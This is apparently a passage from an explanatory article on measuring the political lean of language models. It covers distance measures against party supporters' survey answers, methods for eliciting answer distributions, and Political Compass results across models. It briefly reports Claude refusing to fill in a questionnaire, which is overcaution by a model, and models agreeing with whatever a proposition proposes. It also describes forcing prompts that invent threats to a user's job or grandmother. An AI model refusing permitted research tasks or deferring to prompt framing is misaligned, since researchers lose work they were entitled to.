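The partisan gap limits how much a question can reveal about a model's lean. One way of turning the model's distribution into the Republicans' is to turn it into the Democrats' first and then continue from there. The direct route can't be longer than this detour, so

$$d(M,R) \le d(M,D) + d(D,R)$$

This is the triangle inequality. Subtracting $d(M,D)$ from both sides, and repeating the argument with the parties swapped, gives

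$$\left| d(M,R) - d(M,D) \right| \le d(D,R)$$

In the worked example, the model's two distances differ by 0.22, and the most they could differ by is 0.42. A model that copied the Democrats exactly would reach this limit, with distances of 0 and 0.42. So would a model that always picked option 1, with distances of 0.25 and 0.67. The difference therefore can't distinguish a typical Democrat from someone more extreme.

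Suppose a survey has 80 questions with a partisan gap of 0.05 and 20 with a gap of 0.40. The 80 questions can add at most 4 points to the sum of the differences, and the other 20 can add at most 8, so a fifth of the questions accounts for two thirds of the possible lean. The average difference can't exceed 0.12 however partisan the model is, so a difference of 0.04 may look small but is a third of the maximum.

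By contrast, the closer-to-Democrat share gives every question the same weight. OpinionQA includes questions on whether people trust their spouse to handle money and whether organic vegetables are healthier. These presumably have little to do with party, so a tiny difference in distance decides which party is nearer.

The share of questions on which a model is closer to the Democrats depends on which questions are included. The six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to the Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of all 1,540 questions, but on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions with a gap between the parties above 0.2. These figures imply a share of about 51 to 60 percent on the remaining questions. Törnberg and Schimmel used the 500 questions with the largest gaps for their experiments on the effect of who is asking. Restricting a test to divisive questions makes a lean easier to see,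 but the resulting share is not comparable with one from the full set.

### Other countries and more parties

The calculation works in any country with a suitable survey. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) applied the normalized Wasserstein distance to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, gender roles and democracy. They told three models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, and compared the answers with those of American, Polish and Chinese survey respondents. The largest distance (0.436) was between the Chinese model Qwen3-4B and the Chinese respondents.

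When there are several parties, a researcher calculates a separate distance for each. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* did this for supporters of German parties, including the far-right AfD, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats. It used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which suits questions whose answers have no natural order, such as which problem is the country's most important.

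*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares six models with eight parties on 97 propositions for the 2026 Swedish election. It uses the parties' own positions instead of their supporters' answers, on a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree). Each party's position on a proposition is a single point, as is the model's average score, so the Wasserstein distance between them is the difference between the two values. The study averages this difference over the propositions without normalizing it.

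All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52 out of a possible 4, though GPT was less than 0.001 further from the Centre Party. After correction for the 28 comparisons between pairs of the eight parties, no model had a statistically significant difference in distance between any two parties. The results therefore don't establish that any model is closer to the Social Democrats than to the other parties. Claude was equally far (1.72) from the Left Party and the right-wing Sweden Democrats, so the distances don't put the parties in left-right order.

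## What counts as a model's distribution of answers?

Comparing a model with a party requires a response distribution for each. A party's distribution describes how answers vary across people who each answered once, for example when 50 percent of Democrats answer "a great deal". A model is more like a single respondent, and its distribution describes how its answer varies when a researcher asks the same question repeatedly. One Democrat questioned this way would mostly repeat herself, so nobody would expect her answers to vary as much as those of all Democrats together.

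Researchers obtain a model's distribution of answers by reading its next-token probabilities, sampling its answer repeatedly, having it generate a sequence of answers, or asking it to state the distribution. These methods can give very different results for the same model and question.

### Four ways to obtain a distribution

Reading the next-token probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did, takes only one call to the model per question and involves no sampling error. However, according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), not all developers release these probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens. The first token also may not be the answer, since the model may begin with "My answer is". The paper cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which the most likely first token often didn't match the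 answer the model then wrote.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of each letter depends on the reasoning the model has just written. A single reading of these probabilities therefore covers only one of the many lines of reasoning the model might have taken.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question $n$ times and counting the answers. If the model replies with a bare letter at temperature 1, the counts approach the next-token probabilities as $n$ grows. The standard error of an option with probability $p$ is

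$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an option has a probability of 70 percent, the standard error of its sampled share is about 20 percentage points with five calls and 5 points with a hundred. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five calls at a temperature of 0.7, so its sampled shares come in steps of 20 percentage points. The low temperature also makes the most likely answer appear more often than it would at a temperature of 1.

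Some studies, such as Törnberg and Schimmel's, base their main results on one answer per question, model and condition. This gives a single-answer distribution, with all the weight on one option, which can change the distance to a party a lot. Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and the Democrats' shares are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The model's full distribution is 0.11 from the Democrats', but a single answer drawn from it is 0.28 away on average. Pooling many answers before measuring the distance never gives a larger result than averaging the distances of the single answers.

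For a generated sequence, the researcher asks for many answers in one reply, such as a string of 30 letters, and counts them. These answers aren't independent. The model produces each letter with the earlier ones in its context, so it can balance the string, which it can't do across separate calls. A string of 30 is also a small sample. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, calculated that even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by a total variation distance of 0.115 on average.

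Finally, the researcher can ask the model to state its distribution, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This requires only one call and works with any chatbot, but the model might not give those answers at the rates it states.

### Models describe distributions better than they sample from them

Meister and colleagues first compared the methods on a task where the prompt gave the correct distribution. They told a model the probability that a coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's next-token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the coin's probabilities. The results were much closer when the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the distribution.

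They then asked five models to predict how particular groups, including Democrats, Republicans, men and women, had answered surveys. The questions came from OpinionQA, international polls, and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The table gives the average total variation distance between the predictions and the survey results for two of the models.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
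|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Next-token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Even spread over the options (no model) | 0.363 | 0.363 |

GPT-4's next-token probabilities matched the group's answers less well than a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same share. The distributions it stated were clearly better than uniform. Adjusting the temperature halved the error of GPT-4's next-token probabilities, which suggests that they contained useful information about the group but were much too concentrated. The same adjustment hardly helped Llama 3.

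These models are long out of date, but later studies found the same gap. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods on ten open-weight models, producing 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany. They gave the models a persona (a description of a person to answer as) for each real respondent, then compared groups of simulated people with the matching real groups. Stated distributions fitted the groups well in all four surveys. In the two German election surveys, stated distributions had a total variation distance 0.22 and 0.30 lower than first-token probabilities did. On seven Pew questions, the Wasserstein distance was only 0.016 lower.

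Next-token probabilities were also unstable. Ahnert and colleagues presented the answer options in four ways, with or without letters and in normal or reversed order, and measured how well the four results agreed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated distributions and 0.74 when the model had to write out one valid option.

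In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examined why sampling fails. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answers. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent.

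Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some of these tasks, the log-probabilities of the two most likely options differed by more than 14, so one was over a million times as likely as the other. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides this difference by $T$. A 70/30 split requires a difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so $T$ would have to be about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

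The same thing happened with real poll questions. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 20 OpinionQA questions under five personas each and repeated every combination 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. On a larger set of 100 questions, pooling one answer from each of 100 personas gave an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the distribution directly.

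*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in newer models. One task was to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their age, sex and race. Claude Opus 5's pooled individual answers were 0.73 steps from the human distribution on a five-point scale, while the distribution it stated was 0.36 steps away. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the distances were 0.88 and 0.39. The pattern reversed for Centaur, a model trained on records of psychology experiments, whose distances were 0.43 for pooled answers and 0.78 for stated distributions.

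The gap probably comes from how developers train chatbots, and training can also narrow it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) put target percentages for the answers to opinion questions in the prompt, and models had to answer in those proportions. Training reduced a small model's median error from 0.26 to 0.03.

### Why a stated distribution doesn't show a lean

All these tests measure how well a model predicts the answers of a group of people. Stated distributions are usually the best choice for that, and Meister and colleagues are right that next-token probabilities understate this ability. But a study of political lean measures how the model itself answers.

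If a Republican pollster correctly estimates that 50 percent of Democrats would answer "a great deal", her estimate has a distance of zero from the Democrats. That shows she is good at her job but doesn't suggest she is a Democrat, and she could estimate the Republicans' answers just as well. Likewise, a model's accurate statements of both parties' distributions don't show that it leans toward either party.

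Leaving the party out of the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the prompt then doesn't specify whose answers the model should predict. Suppose the model predicts the answers of Americans in general, and half of them are Democrats and half Republicans. The correct cumulative share at each boundary between options is then halfway between the two parties' shares. A model that predicted these shares correctly would be equally far from both parties on every question, whatever its own answers were. In practice, small errors and the number of independents would determine which party was closer.

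In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) nevertheless treat stated distributions as the models' opinions. They compared these distributions with answers from 66 countries in the World Values Survey, and GPT-5 matched the countries best, with an average alignment of 0.86. This may equally mean that GPT-5 holds widely shared opinions or that it has learned more than older models about how people answer surveys, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

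Errors in a stated distribution don't reveal a lean either, although they can reveal a stereotype. Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats and asked them how likely they were to read various books. The simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats. A model could overestimate how much Democrats read, whatever its own lean.

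For measuring political lean, repeated sampling comes closest to what users receive. If a chatbot gives the same answer in all 50 calls, a distribution that puts all the probability on that answer describes its behaviour correctly, even if it describes the public badly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) draws a similar distinction for travel destinations. Repeated requests for one destination kept producing nearly the same few destinations, while a single request for a distribution covered about 35. The study interprets the repeated choices as the model's best single guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs about probabilities.

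### The smallest distance a single answer can have

If the model always picks option $k$, there is only one way to turn its distribution into a party's. The share $p_j$ of party supporters who chose option $j$ has to travel from $k$ to $j$, which is $|j-k|$ steps. The normalized Wasserstein distance is therefore

$$d(k,P) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j\,|j-k|$$

The sum is the party's mean absolute deviation from option $k$, which is the average distance between its supporters' answers and the model's. It is zero only if every supporter gave the same answer as the model. If supporters disagree with each other, the distance is above zero whatever the model answers, and it is smallest when the model picks the party's median answer.

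The Democrats have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so their distances from a single answer of A, B, C and D are 0.25, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.75. The floor is 0.25, and both A and B reach it because exactly half of the Democrats chose A. The Republicans have shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and their floor is 0.27, at C.

A model that always gives the Democrats' most popular answer is thus no closer to them than one that spreads its answers evenly over the four options. Spreading answers evenly requires no knowledge of Democrats or sympathy with them.

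The same floor applies to real people. In this example, individual Democrats are on average 0.305 from the Democrats' distribution, so a model at 0.25 is closer to that distribution than the average Democrat is.

The floor may help explain why text-davinci-003 matched Americans worse than base models did, since the model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Such a model would be far from any group, even one whose most common answer it always gave. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also sharpened each group's distribution until the most popular answer dominated. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 then closely matched liberals and moderates. The model was therefore good at giving liberals' usual answer but poor at reflecting the variety of their opinions, which matters much less for its lean.

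### When spread decides which party is nearer

Both parties have a floor, but the floors differ if one party is more divided than the other, so they don't cancel out when a researcher only asks which party is nearer. Suppose the supporters of a moderate party choose options A to D in shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, while those of a polarized party choose them in shares of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. With the options scored from 1 to 4, the average answer in both parties is 2.5, the middle of the scale, so neither party is to the left of the other on this question.

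| Model's answers | Distance to the moderate party | Distance to the polarized party |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread over A to D | 0.13 | 0.03 |

A model that always answers B counts as closer to the moderate party, because few of that party's supporters are far from B. A model that spreads its answers evenly counts as closer to the polarized party, whose answers are also spread almost evenly. Neither result reflects a political direction. If the moderate party were the Democrats, only the model that always answers B would add a point to its closer-to-Democrat share.

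Option A produces a tie because every other option lies on the same side of it, which makes the distance depend only on the party's average answer. The party's spread affects the distance only when the model picks an option between the two ends.

Restricting the test to questions with a large partisan gap removes some of these cases but not all. The two parties in the example are 0.17 apart, although their averages are identical. If the moderate party's supporters were split evenly between B and C and the polarized party's between A and D, the gap would be 0.33, above the threshold of 0.2 that Törnberg and Schimmel used for their most partisan questions. Differences this extreme are probably rare in real polls, and on most divisive questions the parties' averages surely differ too.

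This problem doesn't arise on questions with two options. The distance from a single answer to a party's responses is the share of the party that gave the other answer, so the model is closer to whichever party chose the model's answer more often.

### Models that follow the label instead of the question

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found evenly spread answers in most of the models they tested. They asked 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They then read the next-token probabilities of the answer letters.

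All the models were biased towards the label "A", and models with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose it almost whatever the question. To separate the answer from its label, the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives the labels A to D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, regardless of which answers they stand for. Over all possible orders, each answer has each label equally often, so its average probability is 0.25.

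This is roughly what happened with the base models. Their averaged answers were spread almost evenly on every question, even those where the human answers were very uneven, such as whether the respondent had given birth in the past year. Models with post-training varied more between questions, but their answers were still generally closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to the human population, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

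A model has no sex, health insurance or children, so an even spread of answers might be a sensible response to census questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with opinion polls, including the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used.

They found that a group's apparent closeness to a model depended largely on the entropy of the group's answers. Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread. Divided by its maximum, it is

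$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \log p_k$$

which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all options are equally popular. In the worked example, the Democrats' entropy is 0.82 and the Republicans' is 0.92, which is why an even spread is closer to the Republicans.

This casts doubt on some early findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most similar to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that such people might have written much of the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups have the most evenly spread answers of the income, ideology and religious groups in the polls. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, have the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

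They also suggest that the shift towards liberal groups after training with human feedback could be an artefact of label and order biases. This is less convincing, because Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options, and a model that puts 99 percent of its probability on approval of Joe Biden is clearly not spreading it evenly across the options. Before the researchers averaged over orders, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were also exceptions to the link between entropy and closeness on the Pew questions. All three have had post-training, and their pretraining used more computing power than that of any other model in the study.

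### Which problem affects current models

Today's chatbots mostly have the opposite problem of collapsing onto one option. In Törnberg and Schimmel's repeated runs, the typical question got the same letter all four times. More calls would therefore have changed the distances little, and the average standard deviation of the distance to the Democrats was only 0.021. The models weren't necessarily 99 percent certain, though, because an option with a probability of 84 percent also comes up four times in a row about half the time.

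Much of the collapse comes from post-training. Jang and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers followed percentages given in the prompt. They tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The average error was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Additional training alone doesn't explain the increase, since a version of Qwen 2.5 with further pretraining on code did slightly better than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the chatbot version reached 0.54.

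*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that post-training halved the spread of models' answers to the World Values Survey. On one question, a model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a ten-point scale. According to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), post-trained models also vary less than people do over 200 sampled answers. Base models vary more, but many of their answers are invalid.

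However, post-training can't be the whole explanation, because in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the answers of three of the four base models were already too concentrated on three large social surveys. Not all studies find that chatbots are unusually uniform, either. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) predicted individual people's answers with language models and with a random forest, a conventional statistical method. The language models kept between 67 and 85 percent of the human variance, and the random forest kept 72 percent. Any method that predicts individuals from limited information tends towards the average. On partisan questions, the variance was close to the human level, probably because party is a strong predictor of how someone will answer.

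This last result concerns differences between simulated people, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a chatbot repeats itself when the prompt stays the same. Studies of a model's own lean normally use no persona, and without one the answers tend to be narrow. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave open models a personality questionnaire without describing anyone. At any temperature, sixty percent of the answers fell on the midpoint of the five-point scale and the rest on the two ends. Checking only the variance would have missed this problem, because the answers at the ends offset those in the middle and made the variance similar to that of real people.

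Huang and colleagues provide the most recent figures. The leading general-purpose models in their comparison, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced between 53 and 70 percent of the human standard deviation in economic games and personality questionnaires. These tasks aren't political, and the models usually had some information about the person, so the figures only roughly indicate how much current chatbots' answers would vary on a Pew poll.

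The label problem also partly remains, because a collapsed model may choose a different option when the prompt changes. Jang and colleagues used this to get more varied answers by changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt from call to call. This reduced the error on OpinionQA from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the temperature and similar settings reduced it by less than a fifth as much. A distribution obtained by varying the prompt may resemble a human population's, but its spread comes from the model's sensitivity to the prompt and doesn't show that the model divides its probability between the answers when the prompt is fixed.

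## Where do the two methods place language models?

The default prompt contains a question and its answer options, without information about who is asking. With this prompt, almost every chatbot researchers have tested since 2023 has come out left of centre on both the PCT and the party comparison. The two methods agree less on how far left a particular model is and which models are furthest left.

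### The early findings

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte placed it in the libertarian-left quarter of the PCT. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues then asked ChatGPT the same questions with and without an instruction to impersonate one side of politics. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers given without the instruction had a correlation of 0.957 with those ChatGPT gave as a Democrat and −0.118 with those it gave as a conservative. ChatGPT's default answers were thus close to its imitation of a Democrat, which may differ from how real Democrats answer.

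Santurkar and colleagues compared models with real people. The base models they tested matched moderates best, while OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. But among OpenAI's other tuned models, text-ada-001 matched conservatives best and text-davinci-001 matched moderates best, each by a margin of 0.001.

By 2024, researchers had found the lean in many more models. Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most came out left of centre. Yang and colleagues tested 43 models on the 2024 US presidential race and found that 76 percent preferred the Democratic side. (Both results are as summarized by Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*)

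### Six models on three sets of questions

Törnberg and Schimmel applied both methods to the same six models in April 2026. On their own PCT scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −1.23. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18, and Llama 4 Maverick was much closer to the centre at −0.42.

Six propositions count as non-political, so the lowest possible score is about −1.81 rather than −2. A model that always gave the milder left-wing answer would score −0.90, so the five models below −1 must have given a "strongly" left-wing answer to at least a fifth of the political propositions.

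The second set of questions was the Pew Political Typology, a quiz that sorts Americans into political groups. Törnberg and Schimmel used 25 of its questions and scored the answers from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). All six models again scored on the left, from −0.18 to −0.70.

In the party comparison, models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans on 57–63 percent of all 1,540 poll questions, 70–77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions, and 75–82 percent of the 293 most partisan. A model at 60 percent on the full set was still closer to the Republicans on 616 questions.

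The two methods don't rank the models in the same way. On the 30 most partisan questions, the average distances to the Democrats were:

| Model | Distance to Democrats |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 |

Llama 4 Maverick was the least left-wing model on the PCT but the second closest to the Democrats by response distance. The two models furthest left on the PCT were the furthest from the Democrats. They may have answered further to the left than the average Democrat, which would increase their distance just as answering further to the right would. With only 30 questions, the order may also be partly due to chance.

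### Larger samples and newer models

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, the largest recent PCT study, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 26 models ten times each and submitted the answers to the official website. Twenty-five of the 26 models had average scores in the libertarian-left quadrant. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
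| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8 | −4.9 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 |

The exception was Command R, an older model from the Canadian company Cohere, which scored slightly authoritarian. No model had a positive economic score.

The 26 models averaged about (−3.7, −4.3). Strongly disagreeing with every proposition would probably give a score of about (0, −4.4), so only the economic average clearly shows that the models responded to what the propositions said.

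Smaller models tended to be closer to the centre, as were the smallest tested versions of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 on both axes. Gurgurov and colleagues also found that larger models tend to be further towards the libertarian left. Small models may respond less to the content of the propositions, which would move their scores towards the centre.

*Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs* (Hanna and Hanna, 2026) tested eleven models in French, with 20 runs each. The great majority were again economically left and socially libertarian. All eleven strongly disagreed that people with serious hereditary disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce. The model from the French company Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen had statistically indistinguishable economic scores. However, the prompt was less neutral than a bare question, because the models were told that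 the study was about political bias in AI and were forbidden to answer as neutral observers. Claude refused to fill in the questionnaire and is missing from the results.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) includes scores for three generations of OpenAI models. When tested in English, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had almost the same economic score (between −5.65 and −5.71), but each generation had a more libertarian social score than the last (−3.9, −5.3 and −6.1).

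Levy Yeyati and colleagues found an economic score of −5.7 for GPT-4o, twice as far from the centre as the −2.8 that Sakhawat and colleagues found. The studies used different prompts and temperatures, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues scored the answers with a reconstructed key instead of the website. The 2.9-point gap between the scores is larger than most differences between models within either study, so the direction of the lean is much better established than its size.

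No PCT scores or party distances seem to have appeared yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.6, social media posts by politicians from 23 countries and recorded whether the models supported or opposed them. Most of the models favoured posts by US Democrats over posts by Republicans.

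### Exceptions, topics and small gaps

xAI's Grok is the most frequent exception. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, its economic score was close to zero, although it was among the more libertarian models on the social axis. In the French study, Grok 4.2 was nearer the centre than the other models and differed significantly from all of them on both axes, including its predecessor, Grok 4.1. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played conversations and scored them on a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this wasn't significantly different from zero.

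The Swedish study *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* shows how Grok differs from other models on particular issues. On its scale from −2 to +2, Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act almost without reservation (+1.92), but the other models leaned towards repeal too, averaging +0.79. The other models favoured both the progressive proposal and the conservative one, so a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes may have raised their scores.

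The lean also varies by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group text-davinci-003 matched best on a topic was also its best match overall only 57.5 percent of the time, averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. According to Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Ceron and colleagues (2024) found left-leaning answers on the environment and welfare but right-leaning ones on law and order. The models Barmettler tested were on the left in 9 of 13 topic areas.

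Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Each question came with arguments for and against. All the models were left of the parliament's average, but their average was closest to two centrist parties, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. The models are centre-left by this measure, which sounds much milder than an economic score of −4 on the PCT.

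Pairs of the 19 leading models also agreed 92.3 percent on average, compared with 88.6 percent for two members of the same party. If many models are clustered slightly to the left, "all 66 lean left" can be true even if none of them leans very far.

A model can also be closer to one side on a large share of questions even when its average distances to the two sides differ only slightly. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-003's alignment with liberals was only 0.038 higher than its alignment with conservatives. Compared with the base model davinci, its alignment was 0.090 lower with conservatives and 0.053 lower with liberals. More than half of the drop for conservatives was therefore a general loss of similarity to people, and the rest was a political shift.

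### Why most models land on the left

Barmettler found no significant relation between a model's position and its country of origin, or between its position and whether its weights are public. One company's political views therefore can't explain a pattern that holds across companies and countries. The cause has to be something that developers share, such as similar training text or post-training methods.

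The left lean may come from the pretraining text, since its writers may lean left. Barmettler cites a 2022 study by Liu and others that found a left lean in GPT-2, a model without post-training. Alali and colleagues found that changing the language of the prompt moved models' positions more than any other method they tried, and took this as a sign that pretraining text matters. But post-training may also affect answers differently across languages, so this finding doesn't rule it out as a cause.

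Comparisons of models before and after post-training seem to support the opposite conclusion. Santurkar and colleagues found little or no lean in base models, and Faulborn and colleagues (2025) found that base models start near the centre and move left with instruction tuning, according to Barmettler. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of two Llama 3 models on three political tests, and the tuned version was further left economically in all six comparisons.

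A base model may score near the centre just because it isn't responding to the questions, though. The two Llama 3 base models scored (−0.6, −4.6) and (−0.5, −4.3) on the PCT, almost exactly what someone would score by strongly disagreeing with every statement. If the models did that, their scores don't reflect the politics of their training text. The text could still have a political lean that appears only after post-training has taught the models to answer questions.

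The size of the shift is also uncertain. For this comparison, Sakhawat and colleagues took the most probable option for each proposition, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored (−1.0, −1.3). In their main test, which used sampled answers, the same model scored (−3.7, −3.9). The choice of method thus changed the economic score by 2.7 points, while post-training appeared to change it by only 0.4.

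Post-training can change a model's political answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe an experiment by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who trained models on politically slanted preferences in English and found that the answers shifted almost equally in five languages. Post-training could therefore have caused the lean in commercial models, but the experiment does not show that it did.

If post-training is responsible, the human raters could be the source. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, educated and wealthy people, and that the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper were mostly young and college-educated. They caution that the raters for OpenAI's commercial models are not publicly known. AI21 Labs also used human feedback, but its tuned model stayed similar to the base models, moving only slightly in the same direction. The original model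 matched very conservative people better than very liberal ones by 0.025, while the tuned version matched very liberal people better by 0.004. The shift from davinci to text-davinci-003 was about twice as large.

Raters' influence is harder to separate from developers' choices, because raters follow developers' instructions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that developers decide which questions have a right answer and when a model should stay neutral, and that some now also use AI models as raters. Developers can add more instructions and filters after training. They disclose only part of this process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

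There is some evidence that developers affect the political leaning of particular models. Grok 4.2's move towards the centre shows that successive versions from one company can differ, although Hanna and Hanna could not determine the cause. Alali and colleagues asked nine models five questions about Chinese policy on subjects such as Tibet and the treatment of minorities. The answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured the government on all five. The other eight models' answers did so in only 3 of 40 cases. Yet DeepSeek's PCT scores are close to the average of Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 models. A developer's country can thus strongly affect a model's answers about that country's government while having little effect on its left-right score. Alali and colleagues didn't test whether the difference came from Chinese training text or from deliberate choices.

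Törnberg and Schimmel propose that part of the lean arises because the model tailors its answers to the person it infers is asking, typically a researcher.

Another proposed cause is factual accuracy. If supporters of one party more often reject a scientific finding, such as human-caused climate change, a model that answers correctly will look closer to the other party. This could matter for poll questions about science, but it can't explain much of the PCT result, because most of the propositions concern values. Counted generously, perhaps five of the political propositions depend mainly on facts, such as the claims that one's own race is superior and that nobody can feel naturally homosexual. Strongly left-wing answers to all five would contribute only

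$$\frac{5 \times (-2)}{62} \approx -0.16$$

to a score on Törnberg and Schimmel's scale, where most models scored below −1.1. For the party comparison, researchers could test this explanation by separating questions that have a correct answer from questions of value and calculating the closer-to-Democrat share for each group.

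## How much do answer format, wording and language move the result?

Sakhawat et al. and Levy Yeyati et al. gave GPT-4o the same PCT propositions, but their economic scores for it differed by 2.9 points. The gap must come from the procedure or from updates to the model. Several groups have deliberately varied the procedure to see how far the coordinates move. Nearly all of this work uses the PCT, so it is less informative about comparisons with party supporters.

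### Models that would not pick a side

Röttger and colleagues searched for studies that gave the PCT to language models and had found 12 by February 2024. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Only three checked the robustness of their results in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

Röttger and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, all at temperature zero. The first two covered ten models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, Zephyr (a model built on Mistral 7B), and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other two covered only one version of Mistral 7B and one of GPT-3.5.

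In the first experiment, the prompt contained a proposition and the four options but no instruction to choose. An answer counted as valid if it picked exactly one option. The second experiment added one of four increasingly forceful instructions. The first instruction told the model to answer only with the label, and the second added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well.

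| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|
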